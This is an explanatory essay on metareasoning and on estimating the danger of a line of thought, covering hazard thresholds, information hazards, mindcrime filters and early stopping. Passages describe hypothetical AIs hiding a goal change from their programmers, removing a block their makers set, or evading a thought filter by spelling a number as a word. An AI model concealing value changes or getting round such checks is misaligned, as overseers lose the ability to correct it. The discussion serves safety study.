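# Errors in an agent's estimates of dangerous thought when the harms are rare and catastrophic

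## Background: deciding whether to go on with a line of thought

Metareasoning is the part of an agent's thinking that decides what to think about, for how long, and when to stop and act. The agent may be a person, a chess program or a language model. For example, a doctor is metareasoning when she decides that another hour with the literature would not change the prescription. Researchers in the field usually assume that thinking takes time and effort but has no other drawbacks. However, working out how to make a poison or break a cipher can do harm that the thinker never intended, so an agent that can halt its own reasoning needs to estimate how dangerous a line of thought is before following it to the end. A line of thought here means a sequence of reasoning steps that the agent can continue or halt as a unit. The estimates will be wrong, and the errors are hardest to correct when nearly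 all lines of thought are harmless and a very few could be catastrophic, because experience then provides almost no examples of the catastrophic ones.

### Two levels, and the value of a thought

An agent's object-level reasoning is about the problem itself, and its meta-level reasoning decides which thoughts to pursue and when to stop. The introductory chapter *Metareasoning* adds a ground level beneath both, where the agent acts, and describes the basic choice at the meta-level as whether to act now or go on thinking. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) use the example of a game-playing program. Its object-level reasoning looks for a good move, and its meta-level reasoning chooses which sequences of future moves to explore.

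The idea that whether to keep thinking is a decision, with better and worse answers, goes back to 1968. According to Hay and colleagues, Matheson took it from the theory of information value. One can ask what a calculation is worth before doing it, just as one can with a medical test. I. J. Good independently proposed the idea the same year as a way to control search in chess. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a full theory and tried it on the board game Othello.

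The central quantity in deciding whether to keep thinking is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the final decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the total cost of that thinking. Because the definition includes what follows, a step that changes nothing by itself can still be worth taking for the later steps it makes possible, a point *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) also stresses. Stopping has a value of zero, so an ideal agent stops when no available computation has a value above zero.

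In a small case from Hay and colleagues' model, an agent must choose between a familiar option that succeeds half the time and an unfamiliar one whose success rate is, for all the agent knows, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent therefore estimates both at 1/2. It can simulate the unfamiliar option once before choosing. A simulated success raises its estimate for that option to 2/3, and the agent switches to it. A simulated failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, and the agent keeps the familiar option at 1/2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so with the simulation the agent expects to succeed 7/12 of the time. This is an improvement of 1/12, about 0.083, and the simulation is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than that to the agent.

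For longer deliberations the theory uses a metalevel Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of choices in sequence, in which each action moves an agent from one state to another and brings some reward. In the metalevel version the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, plus one special action, "stop". A computation changes the beliefs, with probabilities that the beliefs themselves supply, and costs a fixed amount *c*. Stopping ends the deliberation and pays whatever the best-looking option is then expected to yield. Hay and colleagues prove that the value of any policy for thinking comes down to two terms:

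value = expected utility of the option finally chosen − *c* × expected number of computations

They also prove that an optimal agent's expected number of computations is never more than the value of perfect information divided by *c*, the cost of a computation. This cost limits how long the agent thinks, so an agent that has it wrong will stop too early or too late.

Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that full rationality at the metalevel is seldom useful, because metalevel computations also take time and the metalevel problem is often harder than the one it is meant to help with. Practical systems therefore use approximations. A common one is the myopic policy, which values each step of thinking as if it were the last and so tends to stop too early.

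The theory has recently been applied to language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overlong reasoning as a failure to notice that the expected benefit of another step has dropped below its cost. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), agents with an explicit meta-level outperformed matched agents without one on four benchmarks with three frontier models, at every main budget setting. Models do less well on their own. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models respond only weakly to how many points each question carries when they divide a shared budget of text among several. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) writes the marginal cost of a step as a single positive number, κ, which covers computation but not harm.

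### A price for danger

Callaway and colleagues deliberately leave out harms from thinking. They say computations "have no external effects", so the only penalty they count is for the thinking itself. Hay and colleagues rely heavily on the same assumption. They contrast metareasoning with bandit problems, in which a gambler learns about slot machines by playing them and loses money on every bad pull. They point out that the penalty for simulating a pull is usually the same whether the real pull would have gone very well or very badly. That is surely right for most thinking, but a dangerous thought is a simulation that can do as much harm as a real pull.

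The simplest repair is to add a hazard term. The hazard of a line of thought is the expected harm done by pursuing it, that is, the probability of harm times its size. The rule becomes:

continue only if expected benefit > cost of thinking + hazard

This rule is a way to compare eight rather different cases. It is not part of Russell and Wefald's theory or of the work that grew out of it, and the researchers behind the cases might well have put things differently.

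The agent has only a hazard estimate, the meta-level's guess at the true hazard. If running the simulation that was worth 0.083 uses up 0.01 of that value, 0.073 is left to weigh against the hazard. If the simulation also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a harm 100,000 times as large as the prize, the hazard is 0.1 and the agent should halt. If the chance is one in ten million, the hazard is 0.01 and the agent should continue. Few people could say with confidence which probability is right.

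Some designs avoid multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. They use a guardrail, which blocks an action or a thought when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. A guardrail is easier to build than a full comparison of expected harm and benefit, but a plain probability threshold doesn't account for how bad the harm would be or how much good the thought might do.

### How a thought could be dangerous

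The most familiar danger is harmful knowledge. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Reasoning produces such information before it can spread. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a group that took a generative model for designing drugs and inverted its scoring to favour predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the model generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons, including known chemical-warfare agents. Nobody synthesised any of them. According to the review, the exercise showed how easily one can redirect such a system, but not whether the new molecules are as toxic as predicted.

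A dispute from December 2026 shows how hard it is to quantify this kind of hazard. Jim VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said that they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that early discovery gives defenders time.

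If someone else will soon have the same dangerous thought, the harm done by having it first is only the harm beyond what would have happened anyway, which may be small or even negative. But anyone who wanted to carry on would be expected to make this argument, so it needs evidence about how close adversaries are to having the thought, and the public statements contain none.

Some thoughts might be wrong in themselves, whatever anyone does with them afterwards. For example, an agent that modelled a sentient being in enough detail might create one and mistreat it. Writers on AI alignment call this mindcrime.

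Other thoughts might expose the thinker to manipulation. The standard example comes from Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. In it, a hypothetical AI wonders what a distant alien superintelligence would do. It models a mind that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips, and concludes that this mind will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. The blackmail happens entirely inside the AI's own reasoning, without any message from the alien. Since no known task requires a limited AI to think about such minds, the entry recommends building the first such AIs so that they do not think about aliens at all.

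A critic in the comments was unpersuaded, arguing that a system with that much computing power will already be thinking about how it thinks. What matters, on this view, is whether the system judges its own robustness accurately, which designers have to ensure anyway. The reply was that a powerful system restrained by its own preferences might come to contain something smaller and hostile that was not restrained. Neither side had evidence beyond the scenario. The critic's point is still useful because it places the danger in errors in the agent's estimate of what it can safely think about, rather than in the subject of the thought.

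Finally, a thought could unsettle the thinker's values. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, James Lucassen (2024) observes that most work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) does not try to make those goals survive the system's own reflection on them. Lucassen calls this unreflective alignment and considers it the more promising approach. But for a system aligned this way, there will be "forbidden thoughts" that would turn it against its makers' intentions if it ever had them.

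Lucassen gives a four-step argument for why a system would have dangerous thoughts. First, long projects require "stepping back", the ability to drop an approach that has stopped working and return to the larger goal. Second, this ability is so basic that a system will probably learn it in a general form. Third, the general form would apply to the system's values as well as its methods, so a system stuck on a task might consider whether doing what people tell it is a good goal. Fourth, values made up of conflicting rules of thumb tend to change, sometimes drastically, when the system holding them tries to make them consistent.

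Lucassen gave three reasons to doubt the argument. It works only if all four steps hold. It relies on intuitions about what an intelligent system must be like, and Lucassen suspected that such intuitions have often been wrong, though a ten-minute search turned up no concrete example. People are also a partial counterexample, since they do difficult work for decades without re-examining their purposes. A commenter replied that ordinary life plans rarely fail outright, whereas hard research fails all the time and so pushes the researcher to reconsider higher-level goals. Lucassen agreed that this weakened the comparison considerably. The post only proposes tests, so the danger remains a conjecture.

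### Refusing to think about something

If some subjects are dangerous to think about, a designer might rule them out in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) named this idea in *Epistemic exclusion*. An epistemic exclusion would prevent an AI from modeling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or let it model that part only crudely. In the terms used above, this means assigning a prohibitive hazard to a whole class of thoughts without assessing each one.

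Yudkowsky knew of no one who had worked out how to exclude one subject from an AI's thinking, and the difficulty is that facts are connected. An AI that must predict everything in the world except the contents of your basement will predict the rest of the house better if it builds something that is not technically a model of the basement but does the same job. Similarly, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime could find out by adding its digits, which sum to nine, or by being asked to multiply 3 by 111. Yudkowsky allowed that a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice, since the usual reasons for wanting one do not require perfect ignorance of one subject and perfect prediction of all others.

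One test that Lucassen proposes measures this leakiness. A language model has to find the prime factors of a number such as 20, while a filter blocks every mention of a factor that is not prime. The usual method goes through 10, which the filter blocks. A model that writes "ten" as a word evades the filter and can finish factoring the number. The test uses a harmless forbidden thought to find out how well a block would work against a harmful one.

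Another objection is that the agent may notice the block. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI that finds a gap in its own thinking wherever distant superintelligences come up. Its makers probably put the gap there for good reasons, but a hostile mind that had already taken control of the AI would want the same gap, so a loyal AI might feel bound to remove it. The post relies on this one scenario, and its author concedes there are obvious objections to generalising from it.

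Even a reliable ban on a class of thoughts would require estimation, because the agent would need some way to recognise that a thought belongs to that class, preferably before it has finished thinking it.

### Being wrong about danger

Halting means ending a line of thought and acting on what one already believes. An agent can err by halting a harmless line of thought (a false halt) or by continuing a dangerous one (a missed hazard). It may never discover a false halt, because it never sees where the thought would have led. A missed hazard may become clear fairly soon, though possibly too late for the discovery to help.

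Estimates are calibrated when they match the frequencies or average losses that occur. If an agent rates a thousand lines of thought at a 1% chance of harm and about ten of them do harm, its ratings at that level are calibrated. An agent can be calibrated and still be unable to tell which lines to halt, for example if it gives every line the overall average as its estimate. Checking calibration is also slow when the probabilities are small, because it takes tens of thousands of cases to learn much about the accuracy of a one-in-10,000 estimate.

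Heavy-tailed losses make this worse, because extreme values are common enough to account for much or all of the average. Suppose that one line of thought in 10 does 1 unit of harm, one in 100 does 10 units, one in 1,000 does 100 and one in 10,000 does 1,000, while the rest do none. Each of the four groups adds 0.1 to the average, which comes to 0.4. An agent that learns from 100 lines of thought will meet neither of the two rarest kinds about nine times in ten, and will then typically estimate the average harm at about 0.2, half the true figure. If it meets one loss of 100, its estimate jumps to about 1.2, three times too high. Both errors occur even though the agent's arithmetic is correct. If the pattern continues without end, with one line in 100,000 doing 10,000 units of harm and so on, the average is infinite.

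How much these errors matter depends on four questions, and each of the cases that follow bears on at least one of them. What should an agent do when missing a hazard does vastly more harm than halting unnecessarily? How much protection does a second opinion give if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the thinker? How badly does an agent go wrong if it looks only one step of thought ahead? How much is lost by halting when the abandoned thought might have led to a cure, a proof or a warning?

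## A filter that must never pass a mind: errors with unequal costs

With mindcrime, one kind of error could be vastly worse than the other. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) describes how an AI might commit mindcrime by accident. An AI that lives among people will try to predict what they do, and it will look for the most accurate models of them. Astronomers ended up predicting the planets by simulating their movements moment by moment. The most accurate model of a human being might likewise be a simulation so detailed that it is a person, though not necessarily the person being modeled. An AI could try millions or trillions of such models and delete each one when its predictions failed.

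Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes other ways the same harm could occur. An AI might model alien civilisations or possible future versions of itself. It might also contain a subsystem, say for allocating memory, whose most efficient design is conscious. Nothing limits an AI to one model per living person, so the harm could exceed all human tragedy to date by orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 means "definitely not a person" and a 1 means only "don't know". The test must never miss a hazard by returning 0 for a person, but it may cause any number of false halts by returning 1 for harmless computations. Designers could combine several tests, since a single trustworthy 0 is enough to clear a computation. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick test would clear most of the models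 an AI needs, but he had no nontrivial test to offer.

A trivial filter that never passes a person is easy to write. An entry on the Alignment Forum gives the example of a filter that passes only the empty computation, a program that does nothing. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* gives the version "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person". An AI restricted to what these filters pass could not think at all. A usable filter must also pass enough computation for the AI to do its job, including reasonably good models of people.

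That is hard partly because harmless-looking classes of program can have dangerous members. A simulation of gravity in a solar system seems safe, but Arbital notes that a large enough gravitational system could encode a computer that encodes a person. The AI is also searching for accurate models, so if the test blocks the obvious ways of modelling a human, the most accurate model left is unusually likely to be a mind that the test misses. A designer who measured the miss rate on a random sample of computations would therefore underestimate it.

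### Judging a computation without running it

Bogdan Butnaru, commenting on Arbital's entry, observed that if a designer tested whether a program was a person by running it and asking, the mindcrime would already have happened by the time the test returned "don't know". Subtler kinds of analysis might have the same problem, since a sufficiently complex test could create a person while examining a program that would have created none. The designer would then need to check the test before running it, and check that check, and so on.

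The regress ends only if some first test is so simple that people can see, without another test, that there is nobody inside it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested clearing any function that can be proved not to apply the same step repeatedly to its own output. This test would permit one or two matrix multiplications. People could apply it by reading the program, but it would block most programs that contain a loop.

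Any hazard that comes from merely having a thought raises the same difficulty. The agent has to estimate the hazard from things it can safely inspect, such as the thought's subject or the size and structure of the computation. These will usually be less informative than the thought itself.

Yudkowsky thought it would be circular for an AI to learn to recognise mindcrime by predicting what people would say about it, because predicting human judgments about consciousness well enough might require simulating the humans. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Arbital's entry. He argued that a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's views would be enough to avoid the worst offences, and that the AI could ask about marginal cases or avoid them, provided that this wasn't too burdensome. Yudkowsky replied that a rough definition would miss some cases, and that the most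 accurate models would tend to be among them. They disagreed about how much an AI must understand about people before it can be usefully cautious, and neither had a test case. Christiano's proposal looks most promising where false halts do little harm, since a crude filter will produce a lot of them.

### Where to set the threshold

Let *B* be the benefit of continuing a line of thought, after subtracting the cost of thinking, and let *p* be the probability that it does harm of size *L*. The hazard is then *pL*. Continuing is worthwhile only if *B* is greater than *pL*, so the rule is:

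halt when *p* > *B*/*L*

If the harm would also wipe out the benefit, the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is almost the same when *L* is much larger than *B*.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the same formula to explain why the body's defences so often respond when there is no danger. If running from a lion uses 100 calories and failing to run from a real one does harm equivalent to 10,000, an animal should run whenever a noise has more than a 1% chance of being a lion. When the chance is just above 1%, running is optimal even though about 99 of every 100 flights are unnecessary. Nesse, who first set out the principle with George Williams in a 1994 book, calls it "just a restatement of Pascal's Wager" in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*.

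The 99% figure applies only to noises right at the threshold. Over all flights, the share of false alarms depends on how common danger is and how well the animal can tell a lion's noises from others. Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* works through a case in which a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a flight. If dangerous and harmless noises are equally common and their distributions are two standard deviations apart, half of all flights are false alarms. If only a tenth of the noises are dangerous, the share rises to 89%.

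Doubling the separation between the two kinds of noise reduces the 89% to 65%, which Nesse considers only a small improvement. Nesse also writes that the proportion of harmless noises that trigger a flight would stay at 91%, but this is a mistake, because the 65% is correct only if that proportion falls to about 21%. An animal that can tell the noises apart better avoids most of its false alarms with almost no loss of safety.

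For an agent that halts its own reasoning, dangerous lines of thought may be far rarer than one in ten. Suppose it considers a million lines of thought, of which 10 are dangerous, and its filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly halts 1% of the harmless ones. The filter then catches 9 dangerous lines of thought and makes about 10,000 false halts. Only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct, even though an alarm raises the probability of danger ninetyfold.

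Whether the filter is worth using depends on *L*/*B*, the harm from a dangerous line relative to the benefit of an ordinary one:

| Harm relative to benefit (*L*/*B*) | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 1,100 | Ignore the filter and continue everything |
| About 1,100 to 990,000 | Halt when the filter raises an alarm |
| Above about 990,000 | Halt everything, since one cleared line in 990,000 is still dangerous |

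Counting errors is a poor way to compare these policies. Never halting makes 10 errors and using the filter makes about 10,000, but the filter is much better if *L* is 100,000 times *B*. Improvements to the filter should also be weighted by *L* and *B*. Reducing its false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would save about 9,000*B*, while catching the tenth dangerous line would save *L*.

The boundaries also depend on the base rate, which the agent has to estimate. If only one line in a million were dangerous, *L*/*B* would need to exceed about 11,000 before the filter was worth using. If the agent's estimate of the base rate is off by a factor of ten, this boundary will be too, however good the filter is.

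In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) illustrate the neglect of base rates with a hypothetical airport guard who reckons that 99% of terrorists, and 20% of peaceable people, wear clothing that makes them look Muslim. The guard compares only these two figures and gives extra screening to everyone dressed that way, nearly all of them innocent. Even if one person in ten were a terrorist, an absurdly high base rate, each of these passengers would more likely be innocent than not. A guard who took that base rate into account but treated missing a terrorist and screening an innocent person as equally bad would give nobody extra screening, so the decision needs to account for both the base rate and the costs of the errors.

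False halts can also add up unnoticed. Nesse's example is the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will need a given hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000, and Nesse suspects that a city might be safer if it put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. Nesse offers no calculation, but is right to compare the ban with what the city gives up for it. In the same way, *B* has to include whatever the abandoned thoughts would have led to.

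### Counting the cost once

When failing to halt would do more harm than halting needlessly, an agent has reason to halt at a lower probability of harm, but not to believe that harm is more probable. Psychologists have argued about whether evolution has biased people's beliefs to avoid the more harmful error. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, proposed that when one kind of error has been more harmful over evolutionary history, natural selection should favour a bias towards making the less harmful one. They used this "error management theory" to explain a wide range of biases in human judgment. McKay and Efferson accept the argument for behaviour but object that it conflates behaviour with belief, since someone can act as though a danger were likely while correctly believing it unlikely.

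*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a bet that pays $10,000 with probability 1% and loses $1 otherwise. Anyone should take it, though nearly everyone who does will lose a dollar without having been wrong about the odds. In the paper's experiment, unequal costs led people to make more of the cheap errors and fewer of the expensive ones. A prompt meant to activate a bias towards seeing agents at work had no detectable effect on choices, but it may have been too weak, so this is poor evidence that such biases are absent. The effect of costs on choices is better supported, since it also follows from the arithmetic.

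An agent that both lowers its threshold and inflates its estimate counts the asymmetry between harms and benefits twice. Suppose the benefit *B* is 1 and the harm *L* is 1,000, so the threshold is one in 1,000. If the agent's calibrated estimate is one in 5,000, the expected harm is 0.2 and continuing is worth 0.8 on average. But if the agent multiplies its estimate by ten to be safe, it gets one in 500 and halts, as though the harm were 10,000. If a second part of the agent multiplies by ten again, then without anyone deciding it, the effective harm becomes 100,000.

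Inflated estimates are also hard to detect from behaviour. McKay and Efferson show that a strong tendency to avoid the costly error can come from believing that the danger is more likely, that the costs are more unequal, or from being more certain that the costs are unequal at all. We can't tell which from a record of halts. The agent has to keep its probability estimates separate from its costs and compare those estimates with what happens. It should also avoid treating its own alarms as evidence of danger. Nesse describes people who respond to a panic attack as if they had met a real predator, which makes them more prone to further attacks. An agent that recorded every halt as a danger averted could become more prone to halting in the same way.

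The distinction gets harder to see when the agent estimates an amount and not a probability. Statisticians sometimes choose an estimate by minimising an asymmetric loss function, which penalises errors in one direction more heavily. A standard one is LINEX, short for "linear-exponential". If *h* is the true hazard and *d* the estimate, one version is:

loss = e^(*a*(*h* − *d*)) − *a*(*h* − *d*) − 1

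When *a* is positive, the penalty grows exponentially for underestimates and roughly linearly for large overestimates. If *a* is 2, the penalty is about 4.4 for an estimate that is 1 too low and about 1.1 for one that is 1 too high. The estimate with the lowest expected penalty is therefore higher than the mean of the agent's belief. If the belief is normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, that estimate is *m* + *as*²/2. With *a* at 2, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent should report 1.25.

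Reporting 1.25 is fine if the report is the final decision, as when an engineer chooses the height of a flood wall. But an agent weighing a hazard against a benefit of 1.1 needs the mean, which is 1, because an estimate of 1.25 would make it halt when it should continue. If the belief is heavy-tailed, the LINEX estimate is infinite, and the agent would halt however large the benefit.

Nesse points out that the body does better to err towards too much defence only when too little would do more harm. Very high fevers bring a risk of seizures, so with fever it can be better for the body to err towards too little.

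An extra margin is justified when the estimate is known to be wrong or comes from a model the agent has reason to distrust. If lines of thought rated at one in 10,000 have done harm once in 2,000 times, the agent should multiply such ratings by five. That makes the estimate calibrated. Distrust of a model works similarly. Suppose a model puts the probability of harm at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the model is badly mistaken, in which case the probability is 10%. The overall probability is then about one in 10,000, almost all of it from the chance that the model is wrong. (What to add for an estimate that is merely uncertain is a harder question, which the case of the abstaining learner takes up.)

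McKay and Efferson allow one more exception. If someone can't form calibrated beliefs, perhaps because doing so would take too much brainpower, a bias in the safer direction is better than one in the other. For example, someone who can't judge exactly when an approaching object will arrive does better to expect it too soon than too late. A designer who can't adjust an agent's threshold might shift its estimates for the same reason, as long as nobody lowers the threshold afterwards.

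### Whether a filter can never miss

If the agent must never miss a hazard, *L* is in effect infinite. The threshold *B*/*L* is then zero, so the agent must halt whenever there is any chance that a computation is a person. Critics of the nonperson predicate object that no useful filter could meet this standard.

One version of the objection comes from computability theory. LessWrong's wiki entry on nonperson predicates says that perfectly separating people from nonpeople is impossible because of Rice's theorem, which proves that no program can decide, for every other program, whether what it computes has a given nontrivial property. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that the theorem applies only if being a person depends on what a program computes and not on how. In any case, the predicate doesn't have to separate the two groups perfectly. People can prove that many particular programs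 halt, although no general method works for all programs. Similarly, a test that may answer "I don't know" can be right every time it gives a definite answer. The wiki entry therefore recommends treating possible persons as persons.

This reply addresses the mathematical problem but not the philosophical one. A proof could show that a program lacks some property, such as a model of itself, but not that every mind has that property. A designer who was 99.9% sure that every mind has it would still be running a risk. Another commenter argued that every decision rule will allow some suffering in some possible world, so "we have to use numbers and proportions".

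Some moral philosophers have wanted to keep an absolute prohibition while permitting small risks of violating it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why this position is hard to model. If some benefit justifies a small chance of violating a duty, a larger benefit should apparently justify a larger chance, which would mean the prohibition was never absolute. Risks can also accumulate if an agent ignores every risk below a fixed limit, say one in a million. An agent that pursued a million independent lines of thought, each with a risk just under that limit, would have about a 63% chance of at least one violation.

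Even the people most worried about mindcrime treat *L* as enormous but finite. Yudkowsky granted that the value of the future might outweigh accidentally killing a few trillion simulated people, but insisted that this would still be a grave wrong. Arbital lists, among other options, ignoring the problem until civilisation spreads between the stars, on the grounds that the harm before then is small by comparison. If *L* is finite, the designer again needs a value for *B*/*L*, and nobody knows how to measure the harm of deleting a simulated mind.

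A designer can sometimes avoid the calculation by building an AI that does not model minds in detail, as the Alignment Forum entry suggests. Most of the thoughts ruled out by this epistemic exclusion are presumably harmless. The loss would be slight for an AI that designs alloys, but considerable for one that teaches children or negotiates a treaty.

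## The tornado evacuation: looking only one step of thought ahead

A nonperson predicate judges a computation once, before it runs. An agent that reasons in steps can also reconsider after each step, but then it has to decide how far ahead to look. Looking one step ahead takes the least computation. It tends to make an agent stop thinking too early, which is often safe when thoughts are dangerous, but it can also take the agent past the last point where it could have stopped.

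Callaway and colleagues illustrate the problem with an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She has one supercomputer, which simulates the storm's effect on one city at a time. A simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The penalty is 1 unit for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. Running a simulation carries no penalty, but she has time for only a limited number, so she has to choose which to run.

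### When one simulation is worth nothing

Because the myopic policy treats each computation as the last, it stops as soon as no single computation is worth running by itself. A simpler version of the tornado problem, with one city and a loss for each simulation run, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the chance of serious damage is 20%, the loss is 10 if the damage occurs and the manager hasn't evacuated the city, and the loss from evacuating is 1. Each simulation is right 65% of the time, and the simulations err independently. If she runs none, not evacuating has an expected loss of 2, so she should evacuate. She should decide against evacuating only if the chance of damage falls below 10%.

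A simulation that predicts damage raises the chance to about 32%, and one that predicts no damage lowers it to about 12%. She evacuates in both cases, so a single simulation is worth 0. But two predictions of no damage in a row lower the chance to about 6.8%, and then she should stay. The probability of two such predictions is 0.3625, which includes a probability of 0.0245 that both are wrong. The gain from the pair, before paying for the simulations, is therefore:

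0.3625 × 1 − 0.0245 × 10 = 0.1175

The myopic policy misses this gain of about 0.12 because it never runs the first simulation. A manager who looked two steps ahead would run one simulation, stop if it predicted damage, and otherwise run another. She would run 1.59 simulations on average, so this plan is worthwhile if the penalty for each simulation is less than about 0.074.

The same thing happens with Callaway and colleagues' own numbers. Their manager starts with a 10% chance of damage for each city and should evacuate a city if its chance is above 5%. One prediction of no damage lowers her estimate to exactly 5%, where evacuating and staying are equally good, so the first simulation is again worth 0. A second lowers it to 3.3%, and the two simulations together are worth about 0.29.

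### What the theorems guarantee

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy would perform a computation, the optimal policy would perform one too. If thinking once and then stopping is better than stopping now, an optimal agent could follow that same plan, and being free to think further can only help. So the myopic policy may stop when it should continue, but never the reverse.

They also show that if the myopic policy would stop now and in every state that further thinking could lead to, the optimal policy stops now too. The manager's problem does not meet this condition. After one simulation predicts no damage, the next could change her decision and is worth about 0.20, so a myopic manager who already had the first result would run it. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the mathematics of stopping, covers the general case. A problem is monotone if, once the myopic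 policy would stop, it would also stop in every later state. For such problems, the myopic policy is optimal.

Some tasks for language models are close to this ideal. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), three models revised programs ten times on each of 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and the gains kept shrinking. In *Cognitive Friction* (Di Gioia, 2026), an agent in a simulated medical emergency chose which tests to order while the patient's condition worsened. Giving weight to what later tests might add made no difference, because under that much time pressure the later tests never had any value. This result is only weak evidence about agents with time to spare.

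An optimal agent performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. In the one-city problem, a manager who knew the future would evacuate only when necessary, which would reduce her expected loss from 1 to 0.2. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.8. If a simulation costs 0.02, an optimal manager runs at most 40 simulations on average.

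An agent may run far more simulations than average in a particular deliberation. Hay and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. If each simulation uses few enough resources, the agent does best to keep simulating the uncertain option while its successes and failures are nearly balanced. Starting from an exact balance, two more simulations restore the balance four times in nine (the paper gives one in three), so the agent could still be simulating after any given number of simulations. If every simulation carried the same small risk, the theorem would limit the agent's average exposure but not its exposure in any one deliberation.

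In some cases, there is a firm limit on how many simulations an optimal agent performs. Hay and colleagues prove that when the agent chooses between a familiar option that succeeds half the time and one that might have any success rate, it never performs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, where *c* is the cost of each. If *c* is 0.01, the limit is 22. They prove this by finding the point after which the myopic policy would always stop and showing that the optimal policy must have stopped by then too.

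### What early stopping loses, and two remedies

Callaway and colleagues measured the loss in a separate experiment, in which an agent had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, such as whether a share price would rise or fall. The agent earned 1 for a correct prediction and lost 1 for a wrong one, and it could buy up to 29 pieces of weak evidence before predicting. The myopic policy does badly. If the agent starts evenly balanced, the first piece of evidence tips it to one side, and a second can at most return it to a tie. Since no single further piece can reverse the prediction, the myopic policy stops after one.

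A policy that learned from practice when to stop scored between 6.78% and 35.8% higher than the myopic policy wherever the optimal policy gathered more than one piece of evidence. Its score was never more than 5.19% below the optimum.

Before costs, the value of further thought lies between the myopic value and the value of perfect information, which are 0 and 0.8 in the one-city problem. The learned policy therefore takes a weighted mixture of the two and subtracts a multiple of the cost of a computation. Training adjusts the weights until the policy's decisions earn as much as possible. A weight of one quarter on perfect information would put the value of simulating at 0.2 before costs, which is enough for the manager to begin.

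Hay and colleagues proposed another remedy, the blinkered policy. It considers any number of further computations, as long as they are all about the same option. A manager using this policy would notice that two simulations of one city could change her decision about that city. The policy is never worse than the myopic policy at estimating what a computation is worth, and it is fairly quick because it divides a large problem into one small problem per option. However, it assumes that each computation gives information about only one option. This assumption fails in planning, where learning about one stretch of road changes the value of every route that uses it. Callaway and colleagues had to adapt the policy before testing it on planning problems.

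Their results for two harder tasks, after subtracting the cost of thinking, were:

| Policy | Choosing among 2–5 options | Planning a series of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Think as long as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 | 0.392 |

The optimal policy scored 0.660 on the choice among options. The myopic policy scored about a tenth less than that, and thinking for as long as possible scored over two-thirds less. In the tornado scenario itself, the learned policy made better evacuation decisions than a manager who divided the simulations evenly among the cities, even after allowing for the time it spent choosing. That comparison did not include the myopic policy.

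### Stopping a language model's reasoning

Many methods for shortening a language model's reasoning stop it once the model seems confident enough of its answer. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) prove that such a rule can lose an arbitrarily large share of the value available. Their proof uses two unfinished chains of reasoning whose current answers are equally unlikely to be right. One more word would complete the first chain correctly, while the second would continue at length and fail. A rule based only on present confidence has to treat them alike, so it either stops the first chain too early or spends computation on the second for nothing.

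A guardrail that measures only the danger of the present step has the same weakness, because two lines of thought can look equally safe now even though only one leads to danger later.

Ehab and colleagues trained a small add-on to estimate whether further reasoning was worth its length. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it cut reasoning on grade-school arithmetic by 59% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. It cut reasoning on hard competition problems by only 7%, which is appropriate if the extra reasoning there is useful.

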